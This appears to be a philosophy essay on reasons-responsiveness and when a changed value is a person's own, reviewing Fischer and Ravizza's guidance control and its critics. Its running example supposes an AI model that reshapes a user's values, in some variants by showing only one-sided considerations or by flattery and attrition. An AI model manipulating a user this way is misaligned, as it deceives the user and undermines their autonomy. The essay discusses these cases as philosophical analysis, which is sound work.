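# Reasons-Responsiveness as a Test of Whether Changed Values Are a Person's Own

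## What it means to ask whether a changed value is one's own

Reasons-responsiveness is the disposition to recognise reasons and act on them. A person can have it, and so can a process within the person, such as ordinary deliberation. Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain moral responsibility, that is, when it is fair to praise or blame someone. The most influential version is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their view, people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. They have this control when the process that actually produced the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the "mechanism", is their own and is moderately reasons-responsive.

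A person's values sometimes change because somebody or something has influenced that person, which can make it doubtful whether the new values are really their own. The proposed test is reasons-responsiveness, meaning whether the person still recognises and acts on reasons, including reasons against the new values.

Take Helen, an engineer who has long put her career before her family. She moves cities for promotions, misses school plays, and thinks on reflection that she has her priorities right. For six months she talks most evenings with an AI assistant about her life. By the end she puts family first. She turns down a directorship she would once have jumped at, and she thinks she is right to. There are at least four ways she could have got there:

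- Variant A: the assistant laid out the considerations on both sides, and Helen weighed them.
- Variant B: everything the assistant showed her was true, but it showed her only considerations that favoured family.
- Variant C: the assistant offered hardly any argument. It flattered her whenever she talked warmly about home, and it wore her down when she didn't.
- Variant D: the conversations left her as she was. Then, one night, an intervention in her brain replaced the old value with the new one and left her power of reasoning intact.

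Most people will probably accept the new value as Helen's in A, resist doing so in D, and hesitate in B and C. These reactions don't depend on whether putting family first is the better value. Even if it is, and the intervention in D gave Helen a value she had good reason to adopt, it still seems odd to call the value hers.

### What a value is

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, separates valuing something from merely wanting it. His squash player, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees no reason to do it, not even one that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, though he grants that sex has some value. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. Both may feel the same desire, but they differ in what they count as a reason, so only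 the first thinks he is giving something up. For Watson, values provide reasons for action, whereas a bare desire provides at most a reason to get rid of the desire, which a person may be able to do without satisfying it.

Helen resembles the first man. She valued her family all along but ranked it second. Her ranking changed, and that ranking is a standard she uses to judge how a life is going and to choose when two good things conflict.

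Kubala (2017) reports in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that Watson later decided he had confused valuing something with judging it good. A person can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature but not be moved by them. Kubala takes up a fuller account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, on which valuing a thing for its own sake has four parts: believing that it is good or worthy, being prone to certain emotions about it, feeling those emotions to be appropriate, and treating considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Helen now meets all four conditions. She believes that time with her children is worth more than the directorship, she is upset when a flight delay makes her miss a birthday, she doesn't think it silly to be upset, and she plans her work around the school calendar.

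Kubala himself claims that the first part can be missing. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but he lives in Munich during the 2008 European Cup and is soon following the matches, learning about the players and taking Germany's defeat hard, all without embarrassment. He has come to value football without ever having judged it valuable, and he may still deny that it is if asked. If Kubala is right, values can change without any judgement along the way, which is roughly what one would expect in variant C. Asking Helen what she believes about work and family would also not fully reveal what she values.

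A value also has to last. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes valuing as an attitude that grounds emotional and motivational dispositions that are stable across time and circumstances. If Helen had come home from a bad week convinced that work was pointless, but returned to her desk on Monday with her old enthusiasm, she would have had a passing preference rather than a change of value.

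### Three things "one's own" could mean

Saying that a value is Helen's own might mean that she is answerable for it, so others may fairly ask her to justify it and may praise or blame her for acting on it. It might mean that she is its author, because it came from her own thinking, choices and experience. Or it might mean that she is not alienated from it, so it doesn't seem foreign to her when she examines it honestly.

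Answerability itself divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces to Watson's later work a distinction between attributability, where conduct shows what a person stands for, and accountability, where others may demand better of the person and respond badly when they don't get it. Say Helen leaves a project half finished to be at home, and her colleagues resent it. Her leaving plainly shows what she now cares about. Whether the resentment is fair is a further matter, and a colleague who learned about the months of flattery in variant C might well grant the first and doubt the second. Some philosophers, known as attributionists, reject the gap and hold that attributability is enough for blame. (The word "answerability" also has narrower technical uses. Here it covers accountability in the ordinary sense.)

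Nobody creates their values from nothing. Galen Strawson argues that to be ultimately responsible for a choice, one would have to be responsible for whatever made it seem worth choosing, then for whatever lay behind that, and so on back to an impossible act of self-creation. His argument rules out requiring total authorship of one's values, but it leaves room for a more modest kind, such as being able to change oneself and so become responsible for the result. Helen has a decent claim to this modest authorship in variant A but none in variant D, at least on the first morning.

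The standard illustration of alienation is Harry Frankfurt's pair of drug addicts. Both have a craving that will move them to take the drug. The willing addict wants to be moved by it, while the unwilling addict wants to resist it and regards it as alien to them. John Christman's theory of autonomy uses a related test, which Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, applies to AI: a desire or decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Prunkl concludes that observing users' behavior cannot settle whether a system manipulates them, and that someone has to find out whether they endorse their decisions after reflecting on them. This is a sensible demand, but Helen in variant D could meet it, since she wakes up, reflects, and heartily approves of putting family first. Much would depend on what she reflects on, because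 she might recoil if she also learned what happened in the night.

The reverse can also happen, when a person is responsible for a trait he doesn't want. Aristotle suggested that people can be responsible for being careless when their earlier choices made them so. Such a man is partly the author of his carelessness and has to answer for it, even though he may hate it.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns answerability, as do most rival capacity accounts, which ground responsibility in what a person is able to understand and do. Frankfurt's theory and Christman's concern alienation. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also has a small element of authorship, because it requires people to make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. But Helen can meet that requirement without being the author of a particular value that the mechanism works with. In an overview of the theory in *The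 Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) lists actions, omissions, consequences, character traits and emotions as things it covers, but not values. If Helen passes a test of reasons-responsiveness, the most direct conclusion is that she is answerable for what she does with her new value. Concluding that she is its author requires a further argument.

### Reasons, control and knowledge

The reasons in "reasons-responsiveness" are normative reasons, meaning facts that count in favour of doing, believing or valuing something, whether or not anyone notices them. Helen's son has stopped telling her about school, which is a reason for her to be at home more, and was one before she knew about it. The directorship would pay for her mother's care, which is a reason on the other side, even in variant B, where the assistant never mentions it. Normative reasons differ from whatever moves a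 person. In variant C, the pleasure of being flattered moves Helen a good deal but is almost no reason to put family first.

Responsibility has at least two requirements, which most writers treat separately. The control condition concerns the person's power over their conduct, and the epistemic condition concerns what they knew or could have known. A man who flips a light switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect has full control of his hand but doesn't meet the epistemic condition. A man acting under hypnosis may know what he is doing, but he fails the control condition because he would do it whatever reasons there were against it.

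According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, the epistemic condition can apply to attitudes and character traits as well as to acts. Philosophers have long disputed how demanding it is. Some hold that people are directly blameworthy only for acts they believe to be wrong at the time. Others think it is enough that the person could have been aware that the act was wrong. A few treat the whole condition as part of control, because they think a person who doesn't see what is at stake lacks the right kind of control.

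Fischer explicitly offers his theory as an account of the "freedom-relevant" conditions of responsibility, as opposed to the epistemic ones. This matters for Helen's case because Variant B looks like an epistemic problem. She deliberates as well as she ever did, but someone has manipulated which considerations she has to work with. She could fully satisfy a theory of control, and the complaint about the missing considerations would still stand. Whether that is a defect in the theory or a sensible division of labour depends partly on whether one thinks the two kinds of condition are separate.

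Both conditions also allow for tracing, which means basing responsibility for an outcome on the person's control and awareness at an earlier time. A drunk driver may have little of either at the moment of the crash and still be responsible for it, because he had both when he started drinking. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility, and Helen in variant C might have some. If she noticed in the first month that the assistant praised her every time she mentioned the children, guessed where this was heading, and carried on because it was pleasant, she is in a weaker position to disown the result than someone who never had a chance to notice.

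### Whether the past matters

Suppose that Helen ends up with the same psychology in A and in D, apart from her memories of how she got there. She has the same ranking, feelings, readiness to defend the value and ability to reason about it. On a snapshot account, ownership depends only on the person's psychology at the time, so the verdict must be the same in both variants. On a historical account, it depends partly on how the person came to have the value, so the verdicts can differ.

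Frankfurt's theory of the addicts is a snapshot account. An agent acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, regardless of how this agreement came about. Fischer and Ravizza object that brainwashing or subliminal advertising could produce the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a more troubling version, in which the drug itself has damaged the willing addict's judgement and so produced his willingness, which makes his endorsement of the craving look like another symptom of the addiction.

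It doesn't follow that history matters for its own sake. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be just like his father and is entirely happy about it. Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for his cruelty, partly because of his upbringing. But the upbringing excuses him only because it left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. That inability is a fact about JoJo now, so a snapshot theory that includes moral understanding could account for it. The same explanation isn't available in Variant D. The intervention left Helen's power of reasoning intact, so anyone who still denies that the value is hers can't cite a present impairment and has to appeal to how she got it. Alfred Mele makes the same point with a much-discussed example in which neuroscientists give Beth the values that another woman, Ann, acquired in the normal way.

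Defenders of snapshot accounts reply that everyone acquires their values in ways they don't fully control, and that an overnight change may just be a faster and stranger case of this. But a sceptic can accept the comparison and conclude that nobody's values are their own in the way responsibility requires.

Fischer calls his account of guidance control historical, but history enters only through the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Whether the mechanism is reasons-responsive depends on how it is disposed to work now. Helen reasons as well in D as in A, so only the ownership requirement could distinguish the two cases, if anything in the theory can.

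### Why the process matters more than the alternatives

Fischer and Ravizza don't use the more obvious test of whether Helen could have kept her old value. Their reason goes back to Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones seems likely to decide against the action, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain to make sure he performs it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there, because Black's readiness to interfere played no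 part in what led Jones to act.

Examples like this one, now known as Frankfurt cases, are a problem for a simple theory of reasons-responsiveness. Suppose Jones had found an excellent reason not to act. On his own he would not have acted, but with Black present he would have acted whatever the reasons were. If the test is whether Jones would have acted differently given different reasons, he fails it, although he is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza therefore test the mechanism, the process that actually produced the action, which here is Jones's ordinary deliberation. They leave Black out and ask what that process would have led to if the reasons had been different. They can leave him out because he did nothing and so was not part of the process.

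The same lesson applies to Helen. In a modified variant A, the assistant would have switched to flattery if she had leaned towards her career after hearing both sides, and it would have kept going until she gave in. She never leaned that way, so it never switched. One might think badly of whoever built such an assistant, but Helen still changed her mind by weighing the considerations, as she did in the original variant A. If Frankfurt is right, her new value is just as much her own in both cases.

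Critics of Frankfurt's verdict ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will decide. If something already settles the decision, they argue, the example assumes that a person whose choices are causally determined can be responsible, which is the point in dispute. If nothing settles it, Jones may have had an alternative. Fischer describes his own case that responsibility does not require alternatives as a set of intuitive considerations more than a strict argument. Carolina Sartorio agrees with him that only the actual causes of an action count, but she thinks the theory does not need mechanisms, because the absence of a reason to refrain can be one of those causes.

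Testing a mechanism also requires deciding how to describe it, which is easy in Jones's case but harder in Helen's. In variant C, the process that changed her could be described as "Helen's deliberation", which responds to reasons fairly well, or as "Helen's deliberation after months of flattery and fatigue", which may hardly respond to them at all.

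## How sensitive to reasons a decision process has to be

Nobody responds to every reason, since people overlook some and sometimes fail to act on others they recognize. A theory that ties responsibility to reasons therefore has to specify how much responsiveness is enough. Fischer and Ravizza approach this as they did Jones's case, by keeping the mechanism fixed and varying the reasons.

Their method resembles how we judge whether a glass is fragile. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because calling it fragile is a claim about what would happen if someone struck it. Similarly, a mechanism's responsiveness depends partly on what it would lead to in situations that may never arise, including ones the person couldn't have brought about. Fischer explains that these situations matter only because they help specify a disposition of the process that actually ran, so the method is consistent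 with Frankfurt's verdict on Jones.

Call a situation a test scenario if the same mechanism runs in it and there is sufficient reason to do something other than what the person actually did. A sufficient reason is, roughly, one strong enough to justify acting on it given everything else. Helen turned down the directorship after deliberating about it. Her test scenarios might include one in which she could do the job from home and one in which her family will lose its house without the salary, provided that she deliberates in the same way in both. Three standards can then be stated precisely:

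- Strong reasons-responsiveness: in every test scenario, the person recognises the sufficient reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice.
- Weak reasons-responsiveness: in at least one test scenario, the person recognises the sufficient reason and acts on it.
- Moderate reasons-responsiveness: across the test scenarios, the person recognises sufficient reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, which includes some moral reasons, and in at least one scenario the person acts on such a reason.

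Fischer and Ravizza require the moderate standard.

### Why the strong standard is too strict and the weak one too lenient

Nathan Stout, in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, uses a weak-willed shoplifter to illustrate the problem with the strong standard. The man's desire to steal isn't overwhelming, and he knows that stealing is wrong, but he steals anyway. His actual situation counts as a test scenario because his mechanism was operating and he had sufficient reason not to steal. He recognised the reason but didn't act on it, so he fails the strong test and would not be responsible for the theft.

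Anyone who knowingly does what there is sufficient reason not to do also fails the strong standard. If responsibility required meeting that standard, knowingly doing wrong would show that a person lacked the control needed for blame. People who didn't notice that they were doing wrong would lack it too, because the standard also requires that a person never miss a sufficient reason. Only people who had done nothing wrong could be responsible.

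The weak standard gives the right result for the shoplifter. He would presumably have put the item back if a police officer had been standing beside him, and one such scenario is enough to meet the standard. McKenna notes that Fischer, in earlier work, offered weak reasons-responsiveness only as a first approximation. The standard counts too many people as responsible. Stout alters the case so that the shoplifter would have stopped only if an angsty teenager had been reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. He would have seen this as a reason not to steal and left the item on the shelf. It is hard to believe that this one quirk makes him responsible when nothing else would have stopped him.

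The example can easily be revised to meet the objection that a teenager's choice of novel is no reason to refrain from theft, let alone a sufficient one. In the revised version, the shoplifter holds back because the shop's owner is poor, but only when the owner is called Frank. The owner's poverty is a real reason not to steal, but the way the man responds to it still makes no sense.

Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns, and counting scenarios doesn't solve it. In McKenna's example, Edwina would have helped Edward only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. Suppose she would also have helped him if he had just been singing a Beatles song, or if he had smelled of garlic. She now helps in three kinds of scenario, but her behaviour is as perverse as it was with one. She has no grasp of why Edward's situation calls for help.

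### Recognising reasons in a pattern

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter of their book that develops the moderate standard, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) separate recognising reasons (receptivity) from reacting to them (reactivity) and set a higher bar for receptivity. The shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong has plenty of receptivity, but he failed to react to that reason on the day. The shoplifter who cares only about the Bukowski reader can react to reasons, but his receptivity is disordered.

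Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain regular receptivity with the example of someone who buys a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for 50 dollars. This person would have recognised a price of 5 million dollars as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket but, deliberating in the same way, would have seen no such reason at 6 million. Unless some story makes sense of this, the person doesn't really understand what is wrong with paying 5 million. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that such a buyer isn't responsible even for the 50-dollar purchase, because the strange pattern belongs to the mechanism that produced the purchase.

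Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the person to see how reasons fit together, why one is stronger than another, and that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be too. To judge this, they imagine a third party who interviews the person about actual and hypothetical situations. The interviewer takes the person's preferences, values and beliefs into account and looks for an understandable pattern in the answers. The buyer never actually has to explain himself to anyone, as long as he is disposed to give answers that would make sense.

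People with very different priorities can pass because the interviewer allows for their own values. Helen would have passed before her conversations with the assistant, when a promotion seemed a good enough reason to miss a school play, and she could pass afterwards too. This is a strength, since a test of receptivity shouldn't depend on whether someone shares the interviewer's outlook. But if coherence were the only requirement, someone with a well-organised delusion could pass too. A man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him through the radiators may give consistent answers about when to leave the house. To exclude such cases, Fischer and Ravizza add that the pattern must be at least minimally grounded in reality.

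The pattern must also include some moral reasons. Someone who understood prices, dangers and train times but never saw another person's suffering as counting against anything would fail. The definition doesn't require reactivity to moral reasons, so a person who recognises them but has never acted on one can pass, provided that he would act on a sufficient reason of some other kind.

The pattern also does not have to be perfect. Fischer and Ravizza allow that everyone makes mistakes and that how regular the pattern must be is a matter of judgement. This concession is sensible, but it becomes important when a person has just one blind spot.

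An interview may not reveal whether someone would think of a reason unprompted. An interviewer who asks whether a certain fact would be a reason has already supplied the fact, while in ordinary life people have to think of many relevant considerations themselves. Stout reviews relevant psychological research on autism. In a 2000 experiment by Peterson and Bowler, autistic participants did as well as others at working out what would have happened if a stated event had not occurred. Among those who could do this, 44 per cent of the autistic participants also passed a standard test of understanding another person's false belief, compared with 76 per cent of the comparison group. Peterson and Bowler suspected that the false-belief test was harder because participants had to think of the relevant possibility themselves. In later work by Grant, Riggs and Boucher, autistic children did better when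 the story stated what the character believed, which supports this explanation.

Stout argues that a person could therefore show an understandable pattern of receptivity and still not be responsible for a range of actions. This goes well beyond the experiments on false beliefs, which don't measure responsibility. The distinction is still useful, and it applies to people in general. In variant B, where the assistant showed Helen only considerations in favour of family, she might instantly agree in an interview that the cost of her mother's care was a reason to take the directorship, but that wouldn't show that she would have thought of it when she was deciding.

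### What Matilda would stop dancing for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how the parts of the moderate test fit together with the case of Matilda, who is waltzing at a dance and enjoying herself greatly. She needs money, and she would stop for 1,000 dollars but not for 100. If she would also stop for 1,001 dollars or 5,000, and for other inducements of similar weight, her conduct makes sense, because any amount above her price is enough.

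Now suppose Matilda would stop for exactly 1,000 dollars but for no other sum. Any reason to stop for 1,000 dollars, such as being able to pay her rent, is also a reason to stop for 1,001. Refusing the larger sum suggests that she hasn't understood why the smaller one was a reason to stop, so according to the encyclopedia, her mechanism is not responsive enough.

This version of the example concerns what Matilda would do, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require a regular pattern in the reasons she would recognise. Suppose she tells the interviewer that 1,001 dollars is obviously the better offer and that she would have every reason to stop for it, but that she would keep dancing anyway. She now recognises reasons in a regular pattern, and she acts on a sufficient reason in one scenario, the offer of exactly 1,000 dollars. She therefore meets the definition as written, although her behaviour is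 as odd as before.

The encyclopedia also gives a more ordinary case of someone who recognises a reason but doesn't act on it. Matilda is waltzing when someone tells her that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her. She says that she really ought to go and help but is having too much fun, and she keeps dancing, though she would stop for 1,000 dollars. She still passes the moderate test, because she recognises reasons in a sensible pattern and would act on some of them. If she meets the other conditions, she is therefore responsible for not helping her mother, whereas under the strong standard she would not be.

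### Whether one reaction is enough

Fischer and Ravizza require a whole pattern of recognition but only a single reaction. They justify the difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to all of them. They regard receptivity as a cognitive power, which can be good in some areas and poor in others. A man may be alert to financial reasons and oblivious to other people's feelings. They regard reactivity as an executive power to turn a recognised reason into a choice and the choice into conduct. They think this power is the same whatever the reason, so one exercise of it shows that the person has it.

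The claim also helps Fischer and Ravizza deal with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single future. If determinism is true, a shoplifter who disregarded the wrongness of theft would disregard it again in exactly the same circumstances. Evidence that he could have reacted to that wrongness has to come from different circumstances, and Fischer and Ravizza find this evidence in his reactions to other reasons.

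Addiction challenges the claim that a mechanism that can react to some reasons can react to any. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, who is addicted to Plezu, an imaginary and highly pleasurable drug. In one scenario, ordinary reasons never get him to put the drug aside, but an exceptionally strong one would give him "considerably more energy or focus" and he would then resist. His mechanism seems to react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza reply that the surge of energy brings a different mechanism into play, so Brown's success in that scenario is not evidence about the mechanism that normally leads him to take the drug.

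According to the encyclopedia, McKenna sees no basis for this reading. One could just as well say that a single mechanism was at work throughout and reacts only to reasons above a certain strength. Deciding between these descriptions requires a principle for telling mechanisms apart, but Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuition.

Alfred Mele's example of Fred suggests that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions may be too easy to meet. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years, despite his family's many attempts to persuade him and the many incentives they have offered. He has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of raging fires than of going outside, and if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Because he would react to a sufficient reason in that scenario, he seems to meet the conditions.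 Mele doubts that he is responsible for staying at home, since he didn't bring the phobia on himself and nothing short of a fire would have got him out.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is therefore to blame. As they use the term, a responsible person is a candidate for praise, blame and related responses, and whether any of these is justified is a further question. They wouldn't blame Fred. They call him responsible to distinguish him from someone whose urges are truly irresistible or whose brain another person is controlling. They also apply the doctrine about reactivity to him, arguing that because he would react to a fire, his mechanism could have reacted even to the wedding.

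This has some merit, since Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, and a theory should allow for that. But it is hard to reconcile with Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of Brown's case. If an unusually strong reason gives Brown so much extra energy that a different mechanism takes over, one would expect a raging fire to do the same for Fred. His escape would then not be evidence about the mechanism that kept him from the wedding, and he would fail the test, which is the verdict Mele favours.

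Six years later Fischer conceded more, saying that he could accept Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity requirement, on which people with maladies as severe as Fred's would not be responsive enough to be responsible. The theory would then include "spheres of responsiveness". Reactions to fairly ordinary reasons would fall in the inner spheres, and a reaction in an outer sphere, such as fleeing a fire, would not necessarily show enough responsiveness. Fischer granted that the borders might be hard to draw and that he was ultimately unsure what to say about such cases. He insisted only that the main parts of the theory would survive either way.

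He also maintained that spheres are compatible with reactivity being all of a piece, because someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. The two ideas are consistent, but the doctrine that reactivity is all of a piece was meant to show that one reaction, in any circumstances, is enough for responsibility. If a reaction in an outer sphere may not be enough, the doctrine can't show this on its own, and we also need to know how extreme the circumstances were in which the person would have reacted.

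Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, treat reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree. Their Marcia is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport as she had promised. Thomas breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on television. Marcia would have left her flat to escape a fire or to win a million dollars, so she passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, as Thomas does. But Coates and Swenson think Thomas is more responsible and more blameworthy. On their account, a person is more reactive when the nearest scenario in which they act on a sufficient reason is more similar to the actual situation. Thomas is presumably more reactive than Marcia, because he would have got up for a much less pressing reason than a fire.

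Fischer and Ravizza can agree that Marcia deserves less blame than Thomas, because they treat blameworthiness as a matter of degree and responsibility as a threshold. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, about how to use the word "responsible", and partly substantive, about where the threshold lies. McKenna proposes requiring reactions in more than one scenario, but less than the pattern that receptivity demands. He acknowledges, crediting Mele, that how much less is hard to specify, and suggests making the requirement just strong enough to deal with the counterexamples. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) defends the general approach but argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza ask for.

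The threshold matters a good deal for Helen. Suppose a friend reminds her that the directorship would pay for her mother's care. Helen agrees that this is a serious consideration but turns the job down anyway. If she would have taken it only to save her family from homelessness, she passes the one-scenario test. She may fail a stricter one, and her new value then starts to look rather like Fred's phobia, in that only a disaster could override it. If a four-day week would have been enough to change her mind, she is responsive by any of these standards, and her disregard of her mother's needs is a lapse, perhaps a bad one, of the kind that responsible people commit.

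### A blind spot for one reason

In that example, Helen saw the objection but wasn't moved by it. She might instead have been unable to see it at all. Todd and Tognazzini argue that Fischer and Ravizza's theory goes wrong in cases of this kind, and they thank Fischer for first noticing a version of the worry.

In their example, Tony slaps someone across the face to amuse a friend. The victim's pain is a reason not to do it, but there is no scenario in which Tony's actual mechanism operates and he recognises that reason. Oddly, he does recognise that hurting Jessica, Brian or anyone else he might meet would be a reason not to slap them. In at least one scenario, he refrains from slapping Jessica for that reason.

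Tony's mechanism appears to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, since he recognises a wide range of reasons, including moral ones, and acts on some of them. He had no way of recognising the reason against the slap, but the test doesn't require him to recognise every reason. Yet Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him for the slap because of this gap.

Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's receptivity is too peculiar to count as an understandable pattern. But the pattern belongs to the mechanism, which is the same whomever he slaps. If the peculiarity disqualifies the mechanism, then Tony isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that he is hurting her and that this is a reason to stop. Todd and Tognazzini think this conclusion is just as wrong.

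They consider three repairs. One is to claim that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, so anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise all of them. But many critics already reject this claim about reactivity, and it is less plausible about receptivity, because people plainly can have blind spots. A more modest repair applies the claim only within a type of reason. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we naturally think he is being obstinate. Perhaps nobody who can recognise some people's pain as a reason is truly unable to recognise another's, in which case Tony as described is impossible. However, one can rebuild the case with a Tony who cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason but can recognise every other type of reason, and who faces a situation in which pain is the only reason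 to hold back.

Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a requirement they call receptivity to the actual reason. The person must recognise the same sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one scenario where that reason is present and the same mechanism operates. Tony fails this requirement for his actual victim and meets it for Jessica, which is the result they wanted.

Attributionists may reject Todd and Tognazzini's starting point, because they hold that conduct can merit blame just because it shows what a person stands for. They may think that when Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend, he shows enough contempt to be blameworthy, whatever reasons he is able to see. Todd and Tognazzini try to avoid this objection by stipulating that Tony isn't acting on a morally reprehensible reason, but amusing a friend at someone else's expense may not be as innocent as they need it to be.

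Helen could have a blind spot like Tony's. She might weigh salary, status, her colleagues' needs and her children's happiness sensibly, but not see her mother's care as relevant to the job, even when the friend mentions it. By Fischer and Ravizza's original test, she has the control needed for responsibility. If Todd and Tognazzini are right, whether she has that control depends on whether she would recognise this particular reason in at least one scenario where her deliberation worked as it actually does.

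This requirement is easy to meet. Someone in variant B who has merely never had her mother's care brought to her attention meets it, because she would see the point as soon as anyone raised it. So does someone who was tired or distracted when the friend spoke, so long as fatigue isn't part of the mechanism one has to hold fixed. The requirement excuses only a person who couldn't recognise the objection at all. Even then, Helen may have had other sufficient reasons to take the directorship. If she could recognise one of those, her blindness to her mother's needs would not by itself remove her responsibility for refusing the directorship. It would excuse her only for neglecting her mother's needs.

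### Responding to every reason except the one that counts

Seeing the objection doesn't settle the matter either. McKenna and Paul Russell, who reviewed Fischer and Ravizza's book in *Critical Notice* (2002), raise a difficulty about people who recognise the decisive reason and ignore it. It is easiest to follow with the weak-willed shoplifter:

1. He knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway. The basis for blaming him is that he disregarded this reason.
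2. To be responsible, he must act on a mechanism that would react to a sufficient reason in some scenario.
3. Suppose that determinism is true. In the scenario most like the actual one in which the same reason is present, he disregards it again.
4. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look to a scenario with another reason in it, such as a police officer at the door.

So he qualifies for blame because he would have responded to the police officer, although people blame him for not responding to the wrongness of theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result ironic and leaves open whether it is a reason to reject the view.

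If reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that someone who can act on one reason can act on any, then a shoplifter who would stop for a police officer could also have stopped for moral reasons. Similarly, a pianist who fluffs one passage can show that she was able to play it by playing others, but only if they are about as difficult. Playing a nursery rhyme doesn't show that she could have played a cadenza. Brown and Fred suggest that reasons also differ in how hard they are for a given person to act on, so the shoplifter's response to a police officer may reveal little about their ability to respond to moral considerations.

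McKenna suggests keeping the reason the same and varying the person's background beliefs, an approach he compares with one by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. The shoplifter might have refrained because stealing is wrong if he had just been remembering how he felt when someone stole from him. This scenario gives much more direct evidence that he can react to the reason he ignored, and it doesn't conflict with determinism, because the circumstances differ from the actual ones. The changed belief must not give him a new reason to refrain, however. If he came to believe that the shop was about to go bankrupt, he might refrain because of the bankruptcy instead.

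In Helen's case, this objection is a reason not to judge her by how reasonable she is in general. Suppose she agrees that her mother's care is important and still refuses the directorship, but would have accepted it for a shorter commute or a four-day week. She would easily pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. But if the months of flattery and attrition in variant C had weakened only her concern for her mother, she would pass because of considerations that the assistant never affected.

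A better check would keep Helen's mother's needs the same and change the setting in which Helen thinks about them. She might spend an afternoon with her mother before deciding, or think it over after a month without the assistant, provided she would still deliberate in the same way. If she would accept the job because of her mother's care in one of these situations, she can act on that reason and is answerable for setting it aside. If she would never act on it, though far weaker considerations could easily change her mind, her good sense about commutes is poor evidence that she controls how she treats this objection.

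## What makes a decision process a person's own

These checks work only if Helen deliberates in the imagined situation as she actually did. An afternoon with her mother might only give her more to think about, or it might upset her so much that she thinks in a different way. Only in the first case would her reaction be evidence about the process that led her to refuse the directorship. So anyone applying the test has to say what that process is and which changes would turn it into another one. They also have to say what makes it Helen's, which is the other half of guidance control.

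### What to hold fixed

Fischer and Ravizza use the word "mechanism" loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean whichever of a person's psychological characteristics produce an action. Holding the mechanism fixed must still allow some details to change. If Helen had to have exactly the same thoughts in every scenario, including the thought that nothing outweighed her children, she would refuse the job in all of them and fail the test, and so would everyone else. But if any process could replace the actual one, a scenario in which a hypnotist made her accept the job would count as evidence that she responds to reasons.

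Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no well-developed theory of which decision processes are a person's own, and they ask readers to check whether their intuitive judgements are consistent. They do say that a process can be a person's own even if the person doesn't know everything about how it works or where its inputs came from. They also think that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has directly implanted crucial inputs, or in which the inputs are electronically manipulated.

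The philosopher Michael Bratman challenged John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza with their own example of Judith, who has always been peaceful. Scientists secretly give her a strong but not irresistible desire to be violent, and she hits a friend she is meeting for coffee. She would have held back if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so she meets their standard of responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza say she still isn't responsible, because she hasn't taken responsibility for the "manipulation mechanism". Bratman points out that this mechanism can't simply be the present workings of the desire, because those could be just like the workings of a desire Judith had developed by herself. It can't be the earlier implanting either, because that was over before she sat down to coffee.

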